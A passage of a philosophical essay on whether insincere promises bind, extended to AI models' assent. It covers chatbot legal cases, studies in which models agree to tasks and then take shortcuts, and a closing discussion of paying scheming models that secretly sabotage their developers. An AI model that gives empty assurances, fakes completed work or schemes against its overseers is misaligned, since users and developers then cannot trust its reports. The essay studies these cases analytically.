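6. Ben intends to drive her.
7. Ben intends his words to put him under an obligation to drive her.
8. Ben intends Ana to believe that conditions 6 and 7 hold, and to believe it because she recognises, from what the words conventionally mean, that he intends her to.
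9. The rules of their language make the words correct and sincere if and only if the other conditions hold.

Tom fails condition 6, but Searle still counted insincere promises like his as promises. To cover them, he dropped the word "sincerely" from condition 9 and replaced condition 6 with the weaker condition that the speaker intends his words to make him *responsible* for intending to do the action. Tom meets this condition because he presents himself as intending to come to lunch and means Priya to treat him as someone who does.

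The amendment draws on both accounts of sincerity. It still ties a promise to an intention, but it holds that everyone who promises, sincerely or not, is responsible for having that intention. Priya can therefore complain both that Tom didn't come and that he never meant to. If he had meant to come and forgotten, she could complain only that he didn't come.

Condition 7 adds the obligation to turn up, which is distinct from responsibility for the intention. It requires the speaker to *intend* to be obligated. Tom does intend this, but someone who promises with crossed fingers may not. Searle derives a stricter rule from this condition, under which the words *count as* undertaking the obligation, with no reference to what the speaker intends. This rule is closer to Austin's view and leaves no exception for crossed fingers.

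### Is an insincere promise a promise at all?

Ogleznev thinks Searle should have kept the original condition 6 and accepted that people like Tom don't promise anything. Under Searle's own rules, a speaker should use the words only if they intend to do the action, and these rules are supposed to make an utterance a promise. Ogleznev adds that the amended condition can't distinguish sincere promises from insincere ones, because both meet it.

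The amended condition is meant to state what sincere and insincere promises have in common, so it doesn't need to distinguish them. The original condition 6 still does that. A person can also break a rule for an act and still perform the act. A judge who takes a bribe breaks the rules of judging, but her verdict stands until someone overturns it. In *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969), Searle allows for this when he says that a speaker can perform an act without meeting a condition that is intrinsic to the notion of that act.

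Ogleznev also uses the work of the linguist Inge Egner, who compared promises in Western Europe with promises in some West African cultures, including Koma culture in rural Ghana. A person there may say "I will come to the ceremony" when both speaker and listener know that the speaker won't come, and nobody thinks the speaker is bound to. Refusing openly would suggest that the speaker doesn't care about the relationship.

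These polite promises show that Searle's conditions don't fit every use of promising words. (English speakers do something similar with "We must have lunch sometime.") But Tom is still bound, because the polite speaker is excused only by a shared understanding that the words create no obligation. Tom and Priya have no such understanding, since she thinks he is coming.

In another of Ogleznev's examples, a man promises to spend the evening with his wife and adds, in the same sentence, that he will spend it with his friends. Nobody can tell what he intends or what he has committed to, so Ogleznev says that he hasn't performed a speech act. That seems right, but his wife can hear the problem in the sentence itself, whereas Tom's sentence was clear. The example builds on one in which a husband promises the same evening to his wife and, separately, to his friends. Ogleznev counts each of those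 promises, taken alone, as normal, even though a man who knowingly makes both can hardly intend to keep both.

Ogleznev exempts ceremonial promises, such as a president's oath of office, from the need for sincerity because the formal setting determines whether they are valid. We then need a reason why Priya's question and Tom's plain answer can't also make his insincere promise about lunch valid. Without one, Ogleznev's view has the unwelcome result that Priya could accuse Tom of deceiving her but not of breaking a promise, and that he would have avoided the obligation by being dishonest.

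The fact that Tom promised doesn't prove that he owes anything. Searle held that promising to do something entails an obligation to do it, but Tsohatzidis (2020) argues in *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation* that it doesn't. A man who mistakes *Othello* for a true story might promise to protect Desdemona. He has made a promise, and we could tell him he can't keep it, but he has no obligation to protect her because she doesn't exist. The same goes for someone who promises to find your lost wallet when you never had one. Tom can't use this argument, because Priya and the restaurant both exist. But if some promises create no obligation, we need to explain why others do.

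### A practice with no room for secret reservations

David Hume thought it very odd that people could create obligations just by speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes his comparison with transubstantiation, in which a form of words and a certain intention are supposed to change the nature of a thing. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume explains promising as a human invention. Two farmers whose corn ripens on different days would both gain by helping each other, but whoever helps first has to trust the other. So people settle on a form of words, and anyone who uses it and then doesn't do what they said loses other people's trust. In time, people also come to disapprove of promise-breaking in itself.

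Promising, which Hume considered a human invention, would be of little use if speakers could silently opt out. Hume contrasts promises with the Catholic sacraments, which on his understanding a priest could invalidate by secretly withholding his intention. He thought people never accepted a similar doctrine about promises because it would have been too inconvenient. A person who gives his word is therefore bound by it even if he secretly intends neither to keep it nor to take on an obligation, provided he understands the words and doesn't clearly show that he is joking.

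John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gives a different reason to follow the rules of promising. The central rule is that someone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances must do X, unless some excuse applies. On his account, people must follow the rules of an institution if it is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. Tom used the practice to get Priya's trust, so he has to do his part. Rawls's principle is that "bona fide" promises are to be kept, but by this he means any promise made in accordance with the rules of a just practice, so Tom's insincerity doesn't excuse him. The speaker must act voluntarily and deliberately, as Tom did.

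This fits insincere promisers well, because they are the clearest free riders on the practice. It explains less well why Tom wronged Priya in particular. If he exploited a practice that everyone relies on, everyone seems to have the same complaint. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon raised this objection and also denied that promises need a practice at all. Liberman recounts Scanlon's example of two strangers from different societies on opposite banks of a river. Each has lost a hunting weapon on the other's side, and they manage to promise to return each other's weapons.

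Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace replied with a theory that combines the two approaches. The practice explains why Priya could trust Tom, and the betrayal of her trust explains why she is the one he wronged. The theory is an improvement, but it implies that whether Tom wronged Priya depends partly on whether she trusted him.

### If Priya expects nothing

Scanlon's own theory starts from what a promise leads the other person to expect. Applied to Tom, his principle says that Tom must come to lunch if:

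- he voluntarily and intentionally leads Priya to expect that he will come;
- he knows that she wants to be assured of this;
- he aims to assure her and has good reason to believe that he has done so;
- she knows all of this about him, and each knows that the other knows.

Only Priya's consent or some special justification can release Tom from his promise. Scanlon's principle doesn't require Tom to *intend* to come. He meets all its conditions while planning to stay at home, because Priya is right that he wants to assure her and wrong only about what he will do. Scanlon bases the principle on people's reasons not to be manipulated, so an insincere promise like Tom's is close to a central case for the theory.

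For an insincere promise to bind, the other person must receive the assurance. This is a problem when the promiser has lost the other person's trust. Say Tom has missed ten lunches with Priya and promises to come to the eleventh. Priya says "Fine" but makes other plans, because she no longer believes anything he says about lunch, and Tom knows it. He has no good reason to think he has assured her, so the principle doesn't apply, and his broken promises have left him unable to bind himself with a new one.

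A promise can't bind only because the other person expects it to be kept. If Tom misses the eleventh lunch, Priya may not be surprised, and she may already have eaten, but she can still tell him that he promised. Some promises to the dying raise a similar difficulty. If two people are alone on a desert island and one promises something to the other, who then dies, nobody is left to expect the promise to be kept.

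Liberman mentions Michael Cholbi's version of the expectation theory, which looks at what the promisee is *entitled* to expect. Priya may be entitled to expect Tom even if she doesn't expect him. The natural answer to why she is entitled is that Tom promised and people have to keep their promises, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related circularity in the original theory. Priya's best reason to expect Tom is that he has an obligation, but on an expectation theory he has no obligation until she expects him.

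Expectations explain much of what is wrong with ordinary insincere promises, because people who expect a promise to be kept cancel other plans, turn down other offers and wait for someone who never arrives. But expectations don't explain why a promise binds a speaker whom nobody believes.

### Authority and joint commitment

A person can have a right to something without expecting to get it. David Owens uses this to explain promising. He thinks people often want authority over what someone else does for its own sake, and not only to help them predict or coordinate. When Tom promises to come to lunch, he gives Priya the right to require him to come. She still gets that right when he promises to come to an eleventh lunch, even if she no longer expects him to show up.

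On this theory, it would be strange if insincerity prevented a promise from binding, because authority over someone is most useful when they don't already intend to do what you want. The promiser must still communicate an intention to take on the obligation. Owens's different formulations, discussed earlier, leave some doubt about whether he must also have that intention. The theory works better if he doesn't need to have it, because if people could withhold the authority by a silent reservation, Priya could never tell whether she had it.

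Owens's theory is one of several that treat promising as a *normative power*, an ability to change people's rights and duties by declaring that one is doing so. These theories differ on why the power is valuable. Joseph Raz thinks it gives people more control over their lives by helping them cooperate, and Seana Shiffrin thinks we need it to form close relationships on equal terms. As Liberman describes it, defenders of such theories identify something valuable that we couldn't have without the ability to bind ourselves, and infer that we have that ability. One might object that the ability to cure headaches by declaration would also be valuable, yet we don't have it. A defender could reply that having authority, unlike curing a headache, may consist in other people having good reason to respect it. That reply has some force, but it moves the theory closer to Hume's, which also explained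 promises by their usefulness. Liberman objects instead that these theories leave out some promises. If the promisee dies, for example, nobody is left to hold the authority that Owens describes.

Margaret Gilbert's account of promises extends her account of agreements. A promise jointly commits two people to a plan in which one of them, the promiser, does something. As with an agreement, each must openly express readiness to be committed. Priya's expectations don't matter, provided she accepts. It also doesn't matter that Tom doesn't intend to come, because he is ready to be committed, like the tenant who planned to skip the last month's rent.

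Promises made with crossed fingers are harder for Gilbert to explain. On her account, someone who isn't ready to be committed can bind himself only if he can *express* a readiness he lacks. Wayne Davis's notion of expression allows this and Mitchell Green's doesn't, so Gilbert needs something like Davis's if joint commitments are to hold despite secret reservations.

Gilbert's theory explains release less well. Priya can free Tom from his promise with a text message, but neither party can normally end a joint commitment alone. Gilbert has suggested that a promise could include an understanding that it lasts only as long as the promisee wants. Yet Priya seems able to release Tom even if neither of them has thought about how long the promise lasts.

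### Answering for a resolve one doesn't have

Liberman looks for a source of obligation present in every promise, regardless of the surrounding practice or anyone's expectations. She proposes the state of mind that a promise expresses, which she thinks is a resolution to act if the other person accepts. She argues that such a resolution commits a person to acting, and that anyone who publicly expresses a state of mind must act as it requires, whether or not they are in it.

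The last step binds Tom. Liberman defends it partly on grounds of fairness. People can't read minds, so it would be unreasonable to expect Priya to work out which of Tom's remarks he meant. She has to be able to take him at his word, so he has to act as though he had resolved to come.

Other speech acts also seem to bind people who perform them insincerely. In one of Liberman's examples, Anna forgets her wedding anniversary and her wife Betty forgives her aloud, just to avoid an argument. Betty is still committed to not bringing it up again next week. In another, a student caught using his phone in class apologises only to protect his grade, but he has still committed himself to putting the phone away.

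An insincere promise still binds only if the promisee accepts it and both people understand it as a promise. Someone might tell her personal trainer that she has resolved to lift weights five times a week, as long as the trainer will work with her. If the trainer says yes, the resolution is public and the trainer has accepted it, but neither of them thinks either has made a promise.

Hume would have objected to the second step because he thought that merely resolving to do something imposes no obligation to do it, as UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* explain. Liberman agrees that a private resolution isn't a moral matter. If you resolve to try Thai food and go for pizza again out of habit, you are being a little irrational, but you don't wrong anyone. The moral obligation comes from making the resolution conditional on another person. If you tell your family that you have resolved to give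 an heirloom to one cousin if she'll take it, and she says yes, you slight her by giving it to another cousin.

Liberman claims only that this produces a fairly weak obligation. A passenger on a delayed plane might promise a stranger to write a bad review of the airline. Nobody will ever check, and the review won't affect the company. Breaking the promise would still be a small failing. Most promises also come with other reasons to keep them, including the expectations and practices that the rival theories describe.

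The theory is weakest in Tom's case. Resolutions commit people because they can't achieve anything difficult without sticking to their plans. Tom has no plan to come to lunch, so staying at home doesn't undermine one. Liberman says she can't fully defend the claim that expressing a resolution makes a person subject to the norms of resolutions. Her point about fairness is persuasive, but it would apply to Tom whatever state his promise expressed, so it may explain his obligation better than anything about resolutions does.

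That point also supports the other theories. Practices, authority and joint commitments are useful only if people can take one another's words at face value. No theory considered here requires the promiser to intend to *do* what he promises. The theories disagree about what has to be true of the other person, and about whether a promiser must really intend to be obligated.

### Contract law and the sale of a farm

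Courts dealt with Tom's excuse long before Austin did. In ancient Rome, people could make a binding promise by question and answer: "Do you promise?" "I promise." Modern common-law courts generally won't enforce a promise unless the other side gave something of value (called consideration) in exchange, so Priya couldn't sue Tom over lunch. But when there is a bargain, courts decide whether someone agreed to it by what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood, which lawyers call the objective test.

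The best-known American example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, which Virginia's highest court decided in 1954. W. O. Lucy had wanted A. H. Zehmer's farm for years. One evening in December 1952, over drinks at Zehmer's restaurant, he offered $50,000 for it. Zehmer wrote a sales agreement on the back of a restaurant bill, and he and his wife signed it. When Lucy tried to complete the purchase, Zehmer said that it had been a joke and that he had only wanted to get Lucy to admit he didn't have the money. He had whispered this to his wife but had not told Lucy.

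The court made the Zehmers sell. The two men had discussed the sale for about forty minutes, and Zehmer had rewritten the note so that his wife could sign too. The deal looked serious to Lucy. The court held that Zehmer's unstated intention made no difference if his words and actions reasonably appeared to show agreement.

Under section 116 of Germany's Civil Code, a declaration isn't void merely because the speaker secretly doesn't want what they declare, but it is void if they make it to someone who knows about the reservation. Under section 118, a declaration is void if the speaker isn't serious and expects others to notice. This holds even if the listener takes it seriously, though the speaker may have to compensate anyone who reasonably relied on it. Zehmer would have had trouble using section 118 because he kept the joke from Lucy.

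Insincerity can make a promiser's legal position worse. Someone who makes a promise they don't intend to keep, in order to get another person to act on it, may commit *promissory fraud* by misrepresenting their intention. This can give the victim remedies beyond those for an ordinary breach, such as undoing the deal or, in some places, punitive damages. The victim has to prove that the promiser lacked the intention when making the promise, and showing that they later broke it isn't usually enough. This is close to Searle's amendment, because promisers are responsible for having the intention they expressed as well as for doing what they promised.

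Courts have practical reasons for these rules, since judges can't inspect a seller's mind and businesses need to know which agreements they can rely on. So the law doesn't prove that Tom has a moral obligation, but it does show that people who have had to settle many such disputes rejected the secret reservation as an excuse, as Austin did.

### What does release a speaker

Some excuses do free a speaker from being bound. Austin notes that words spoken in a play, a poem or a joke aren't used seriously. The same is true of words spoken in a rehearsal when everyone knows it is one. In these cases, the other person can see that no promise is being made, so they have nothing to take at face value.

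Hume argued that signs of joking prevent an obligation, but signs of deceit don't. If Priya guesses that Tom is trying to fool her and accepts his promise anyway, he is still bound. The German rule, which makes a declaration void if the other party knows about the reservation, doesn't conflict with this, because it concerns someone who doesn't want the declaration to take effect at all. Tom does want Priya to have his promise and is only planning to break it, so her knowing his plan doesn't make the promise void.

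A speaker may also be unable to make a promise. Hume excused people who use words they don't understand, and small children and sleepers are in much the same position. The listener may not be able to tell. Someone delirious with fever might sound well over the phone and say "I promise" without knowing what he is saying. He isn't bound, and the listener is unlucky.

Duress is a separate issue from whether the speaker is sincere or understands the promise. Austin groups it with accidents and mistakes, which can reduce a person's responsibility for any action, spoken or not. Hume compared two men who make promises out of fear for their lives. A badly wounded man who promises to pay a surgeon is bound, but a man who promises to pay a robber isn't. Hume thought the cases were so alike that this difference could arise only if our moral feelings about promises rest on public interest and convenience,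 and he took that as further evidence that promising is a human invention. There is no public interest in rewarding someone who creates a danger in order to get a promise. Gilbert would say that the robber's victim is still committed and merely has excellent reasons not to pay.

Finally, whether a promise binds depends on the other person's response. Austin thought that a promise normally has to be heard and understood as a promise. The philosopher Stephen Darwall compares promises to gifts, which nobody can force on someone who refuses them. Priya can also always release Tom from his promise later.

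Insincerity lacks both features that make these excuses reasonable. A listener can recognize a joke, but Tom hides his intention from Priya. The feverish man and the robber's victim couldn't help their situation, but Tom could have said no, or said that he might not come. Allowing his excuse would let him benefit from hiding something he could easily have disclosed.

The man who goes through a wedding thinking it is a rehearsal is a hard case because his mistake is hidden from the bride, but he didn't choose to hide it. It seems fair to release him from the marriage, as Owens does, while expecting him to make up for some of the harm. German law treats jokes that are taken seriously in much the same way.

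### Conceding a point one doesn't believe

If Ben says "I agree" when Ana claims that the bridge is closed, he hasn't promised to do anything about the bridge. His endorsement can still bind him, whether or not he believes it, because people hold one another to what they have granted in an argument. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Thomas Hobbes explains what is wrong with breaking one's word by comparing it to the "absurdity" of scholars who contradict what they maintained at the start of a debate.

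Medieval logicians played a debating game called *obligationes*. One player put forward a sentence, typically a false one, such as "You are in Rome" said to someone in Paris. If the other player accepted it, he had to grant whatever followed from it and deny whatever was incompatible with it, regardless of where he believed he was. He was bound in this way until the game ended or he contradicted himself.

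The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed a modern version in his book *Fallacies* (1970). Each participant in a discussion has a "commitment store", a list of the statements they have made or accepted. The rules add statements to the list and sometimes let participants remove them. Hamblin stressed that the list needn't match what anyone believes, because saying something commits a speaker to it either way.

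How much this requires of Ben depends on whether he conceded the point or asserted it, a distinction Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe draw in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). Someone who concedes a point lets the other person use it as a premise but doesn't have to prove it, while someone who asserts it can be asked for reasons. "I'll grant you that" usually signals a concession. Ben's "I agree" sounds more like an assertion, and Searle held that an assertion creates an obligation to give evidence if challenged. Liberman thinks even an insincere speaker should be prepared to defend the claim unless they are going to retract it.

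An insincere endorsement therefore does bind the speaker, but Ben can usually end his commitment by saying that he was wrong or spoke too soon, whereas only Priya can release Tom from his promise. Retracting is harder in some settings. In American federal courts, for example, a fact that one side has formally admitted counts as established for that case unless the judge lets that side withdraw the admission. In ordinary conversation, retracting a claim is easy, but if Ana has already taken the long way round, Ben is still responsible for her detour.

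Insincerity also has opposite consequences for the two men. Tom should go to lunch, even though he was lying when he said he intended to. Ben should take back the claim he thinks is false, since defending it would mean telling Ana more lies.

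## Whether insincere assent from a model binds anyone

Tom owes Priya lunch even though he lied about meaning to come, because insincerity doesn't stop a promise from binding. But his case may not show that a model that says "Agreed" is bound whether or not it meant it. If it did, nobody would need to find out what was going on inside the model to know whether it was bound.

But the reasoning about Tom shows only that insincerity is no excuse. Being left-handed is no excuse for missing jury service either, yet it doesn't follow that a left-handed tourist has to serve. Tom is bound because he promised and because he is the kind of party that can owe someone lunch. Anyone who wants the same conclusion about a model has to establish both separately.

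### When there is nobody to owe anything

If either condition fails, the model's "Agreed" is a misfire rather than an abuse like Tom's bad promise, because a speaker who can't owe anything hasn't made a promise.

Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, asks whether a model performs a speech act at all when it produces words such as a promise. People receive promises, orders and job offers by email, and they can no longer be confident that a person wrote them. They could count an email as a promise only if they know a person wrote it. That would preserve the traditional view that speech acts need a speaker's intention, but it would make email much less useful. Or they could count model-written promises as promises and give up the traditional view. Cousens prefers the second option, and suggests that an utterance's force depends on what it adds to the "conversational score",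 the philosopher David Lewis's term for a running record of where a conversation stands.

On this proposal, a model could promise without intending anything, but the promise still wouldn't give it an obligation. The score can record that a user is due fifty opened files, but someone has to owe the user those files, and recording an obligation doesn't make the model capable of having one. This hardly matters for most emails, because a person or company sent the message and can answer for it.

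The table separates sincerity from the ability to be bound. Nobody knows for certain what state the model is in during the three exchanges, so each entry assumes a particular state.

| | Speaker has the state the words express | Speaker lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Able to be bound** | Ben agrees to collect Ana and intends to. He owes her a lift. | Tom promises lunch and plans to stay at home. He owes Priya lunch, and his promise is an abuse. |
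| **Not able to be bound** | A six-year-old signs a mortgage and fully intends to pay. She owes nothing. *Offer exchange*, if the model intends to report every fault. | A six-year-old signs a mortgage and plans to spend the money on sweets. She owes nothing. *Fifty-files exchange*, if the model plans to use a shortcut. *Subtraction exchange*, if the model still treats 6 as the answer. |

All three exchanges are in the bottom row because ordinary chatbots probably can't owe anything, though an agent with lasting goals might belong in a higher row. Moving a case from left to right changes what we should think of the speaker but not what the speaker owes, which depends only on the row.

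The subtraction exchange fits least well. Endorsing a claim mainly commits a speaker to defend or retract it. A speaker can take on that commitment very easily in a debate that uses one of Hamblin's commitment stores, which record what each participant has accepted. A user could hold the model to "18 minus 12 is 5" and make it grant that 5 plus 12 is 18, whatever it believes, because the rules apply to any participant. But if the user relies on the answer and orders five chairs for six guests, the model can't owe them an apology or compensation.

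### What the theories of promising imply

Every theory of promising discussed earlier can explain why Tom owes Priya lunch, at least if she believed him. The theories give different results for a model because each relies on a different fact about the promiser or the person promised.

| Theory | Is an ordinary chatbot bound? | Premise that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| **Practice (Hume)** | No | A promiser understands the words and has something to lose if people stop trusting it |
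| **Fair play (Rawls)** | No, but its deployer may be | A promiser has voluntarily accepted the benefits of the practice |
| **Expectations (Scanlon)** | At most to users who can reasonably rely on it | A promiser aims to assure the other person and has good reason to think it has done so |
| **Authority (Owens)** | Probably not | A promise gives the other person a right over the promiser that they didn't have before |
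| **Joint commitment (Gilbert)** | Only if it has a will of its own | Each party can express readiness to be committed with the other |
| **Expressed resolve (Liberman)** | Yes, if norms for resolutions apply to it | Publicly expressing a state makes the speaker subject to its norms |

Liberman's theory gives the most support to the inference from Tom to the model, since it doesn't require a promiser to have the resolve that a promise expresses. "Agreed, I'll open each one in turn" plainly expresses such a resolve. But people need norms for resolutions because they have long-term plans to stick to. An agent that works on a project for weeks has such plans too, so those norms might apply to it. It is harder to see how they apply to a chatbot that answers one question and stops. Liberman's point about fairness still applies to models, since their users can't read minds either. That is a good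 reason for somebody to take responsibility for the words, but it doesn't show that the model can.

On Owens's theory, Tom's promise gives Priya a say over his afternoon. But someone who asks an assistant to open fifty files already has about as much say over it as they will get, because the assistant is there to follow reasonable instructions. The theory therefore has the odd consequence that the assistant's "Agreed" adds little. A model's promise would add something if the model were otherwise free to refuse, or if it kept its word when other people told it not to. Most of the assistants that Wei and colleagues tested didn't keep their word in that situation, so the people they had promised gained hardly any authority.

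On Gilbert's account, neither party can end a joint commitment alone. A deployer can still have a joint commitment with a model despite being able to rewrite its instructions or replace the model overnight. An employer can also lock out an employee in the middle of a contract, and we would call that a violation of their agreement, not evidence that they never had one. But it is doubtful whether a model has any will to contribute to a joint decision.

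Rawls's theory suggests that a model's promise binds the company that deploys it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that promissory obligations are voluntary, since we don't have to make promises but must keep the ones we make. Models can decline requests, so their promises may be voluntary in a thin sense. But a chatbot doesn't obviously benefit from people's habit of trusting one another's word. The company does, because users treat "Agreed" from a chatbot much as they would from a person, and keep using the product. If anyone is free riding on the practice of promising, it is a company that profits from this trust and then disowns what its model said.

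### A yes from something that always says yes

On Scanlon's theory, a promise binds because it gives the other person an assurance they wanted. A user who knows that models say yes to nearly everything may get little assurance from another yes.

$$\frac{P(\text{will do it} \mid \text{yes})}{P(\text{won't do it} \mid \text{yes})} = \frac{P(\text{will do it})}{P(\text{won't do it})} \times \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{will do it})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{won't do it})}$$

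Suppose a model says yes to 99% of the tasks it will carry out and to 90% of those it won't. A user who gave the model a 50% chance of carrying out a task before asking should raise that to about 52% after a yes. If the model said yes to only 10% of the tasks it wouldn't carry out, a yes would raise the figure to 91%. A user who knew how often the models in Shin's experiment took the shortcut after agreeing would have learned almost nothing from "Agreed".

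The user might still expect the model to do the work because it has a good record. A sensible operator of the workplace assistants that Kang and colleagues tested, for example, would rely on the record and ignore the declarations of commitment, which were all alike. Scanlon's principle concerns expectations that the promiser creates by promising, so if the user would have expected the same without the yes, the yes hasn't created an obligation.

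Trained agreeableness can weaken an obligation without making anyone insincere. If a friend accepts every invitation and means it each time, but on the night goes to whichever party is nearest, he isn't lying when he accepts, but hosts wouldn't count on him to come.

This result depends on both the user and the model. The same "Agreed" might bind a model to a newcomer but not to an engineer who has read the research. GPT-6.1 Sol made far fewer empty promises than the smaller models that Tang and colleagues tested, so users have more reason to rely on its agreement.

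Suppose Tom has insincerely agreed to lunch with Priya ten times, and she doesn't believe him the eleventh time. It would be perverse to excuse him because she no longer trusts him, since he caused that. A model that agrees too easily may also lose users' trust, but not by choice, since it learned the habit in training. If a user still has a complaint after learning not to believe the model's agreement, it is better directed at the developer or deployer than at the model.

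### Who else might be bound

In the fifty-files exchange, a deployer could owe the user something in either of two ways. If it arranged for the model's "Agreed" to count as the deployer's own promise, it must ensure that the fifty files are opened. If it carelessly let the model mislead the user, it must compensate the user for whatever they lost by believing the model. The deployer doesn't inherit either obligation from the model, because the model had none.

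Carelessness is fairly easy to show for some promises. Tang and colleagues built a checker that compares what a model promises with the tools it has, and can have a reply rewritten before the user sees it. A deployer that lets its chatbot promise reminders it has no way to send can't claim that the problem was impossible to foresee.

In the offer exchange, the deployer promises that an engineer will read each fault report. If the model's "I accept" misfires, then on Gilbert's account there is no joint commitment, and the deployer owes nothing under it. On Bach's account, the deployer has made its own conditional promise. The model can meet the condition by reporting faults, so the deployer could be bound even if the model never owed anyone a report.

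This works only if one can owe something to a model. A promise is normally owed to someone who can accept it and who has a complaint if the promiser breaks it, so the doubts about whether models have interests also apply here. The doubts about the promiser don't apply, because a company can make promises and owe things. If the company never intended an engineer to read the reports, that doesn't excuse it any more than it excused Tom.

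### The Air Canada ruling

Legal disputes about chatbots have mostly concerned the company that operates the chatbot. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew to Toronto and back at full price and applied for a refund, which the airline refused.

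The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, roughly the refund the chatbot had described, plus interest and fees. This left Moffatt about as well off as if Air Canada had kept a promise, but the tribunal didn't find that anyone had made one. It found *negligent misrepresentation*, which means that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, carelessly gave misleading information, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on it. A claim of this kind can succeed against a company whose employee made an honest mistake, so the tribunal had no reason to ask whether the chatbot was sincere.

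The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the ruling leaves open what happens when a chatbot's assurance conflicts with a written contract that the company puts in evidence.

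Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the *Moffatt* decision as a small step from earlier law on automated tools, including an American case in which an insurer had to honour a policy renewal made by its computer.

### Later cases

A German court has since gone further in treating a model's output as the company's own speech. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, reports that on 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI-written search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. But the publishers were complaining about what other people might read, so the case doesn't establish when a user may rely on a promise a model makes to them.

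*AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a Chinese case about a chatbot's promise. In June 2025, a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it gave the wrong location for the main campus. The chatbot insisted that it was right, promised to pay Liang 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

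The court held that an AI system can't make a legally recognised declaration of intent because it has no civil capacity. It also refused to treat the promise as the company's. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, that part of the ruling was about the specific circumstances of the case, so a company might be bound in other cases. The company had warned users about errors, and the court found no fault on its part.

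The Canadian and Chinese rulings are easier to reconcile than their results suggest. Neither treats the chatbot as a party that could owe money. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to tell customers about things like fares, so customers had reason to take its answers as the airline's. In the Chinese case, users had no reason to expect the company to stake 100,000 yuan on the location of a campus.

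American lawyers would treat such promises much as the court treated Zehmer's promise to sell his farm. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) argues that an AI system's hidden intent will matter less than how a reasonable person could interpret its words. Under a related rule in agency law, called apparent authority, a business may have to honour a deal made by someone it reasonably appeared to have authorised.

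These standards take into account how a customer got the chatbot to agree. One customer manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) says it seems unreasonable to think this was still an approved way to buy a car, but it is less definite about a customer who simply offered the sticker price. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes an online shop whose chatbot ended up offering a customer 80% off and generating a discount code. The shop's system rejected the code, and the owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. In December 2024, a federal magistrate judge in California considered whether people can sue over a customer-service chatbot's assurances. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024) sums up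 the answer as "maybe", though the plaintiff lost.

### The UN model law on automated contracting

The United Nations has a commission on international trade law, known as UNCITRAL, which writes model laws that countries can choose to enact. It adopted one on automated contracting in July 2024. As UNCITRAL (2025) sets it out, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed what the computer system did in forming it. If the parties have agreed on whose acts the system's outputs are, that agreement applies. Otherwise they belong to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for businesses that contract this way, in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026).)

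An optional article deals with surprises. The other party can't rely on what a system did if two things are both true:

- the person using the system could not reasonably have expected it;
- the other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

The customer with the $1 Tahoe clearly meets the second condition. The first is less certain, because a dealership with even a little knowledge of chatbots can reasonably expect one to agree to silly things. On Scanlon's theory, a chatbot's agreeableness gave the user less reason to rely on its yes, but here it also makes it harder for the deployer to claim that the yes was unexpected. The dealership's better argument is that it could not have expected a sale on those particular terms.

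UNCITRAL considered adding a rule about state of mind, since questions in contract law sometimes depend on what a party intended or knew. One suggestion was to infer a party's state of mind from how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone put it to use. The commission left the matter to judges. Either way, the relevant state of mind is that of the person or company using the system.

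The model law doesn't address whether the system itself could owe anything, because it treats such systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". The guide to the law avoids calling them "autonomous", or calling their outputs "decisions", in case those words suggest that the systems have a will. Legislatures can grant legal personality, and companies have it without having minds. A court can therefore find that a chatbot has no legal capacity under current law without refuting a philosopher who thinks that an agent with lasting goals could owe its user something morally.

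In the offer exchange, if the deployer is using the model, the default rule would attribute the model's "I accept" to the deployer, so there would be no second party and no contract.

### Deals that don't rely on the model's word

Some researchers want to make agreements even with models they have reason to distrust. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025, concerns a model that secretly works against its developers but is too weak to take power. The developers would offer to pay it to reveal that it is misaligned, report security holes and stop sabotaging their research. Such a model's "I accept" would be worth very little by itself, so the proposal relies on other things.

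The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests, since a model can't enforce a contract in court. A third party would hold most of the money in escrow until the conditions were met. Years later, people with better tools for understanding models would review the stored records and judge whether the model had kept its side of the deal. The model would be paid only if humans were still in control, which would give it a reason to help keep them in control. The developers would also train the model on documents about the deal, so that information about it would be available in every conversation, not just the one in which the model agreed.

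Redwood Research recognises that a model might say yes "for no particular reason", and suggests paying only models that were actually scheming and able to help. This is a sensible way to deal with trained agreeableness, because saying yes then has almost no effect on who gets paid.

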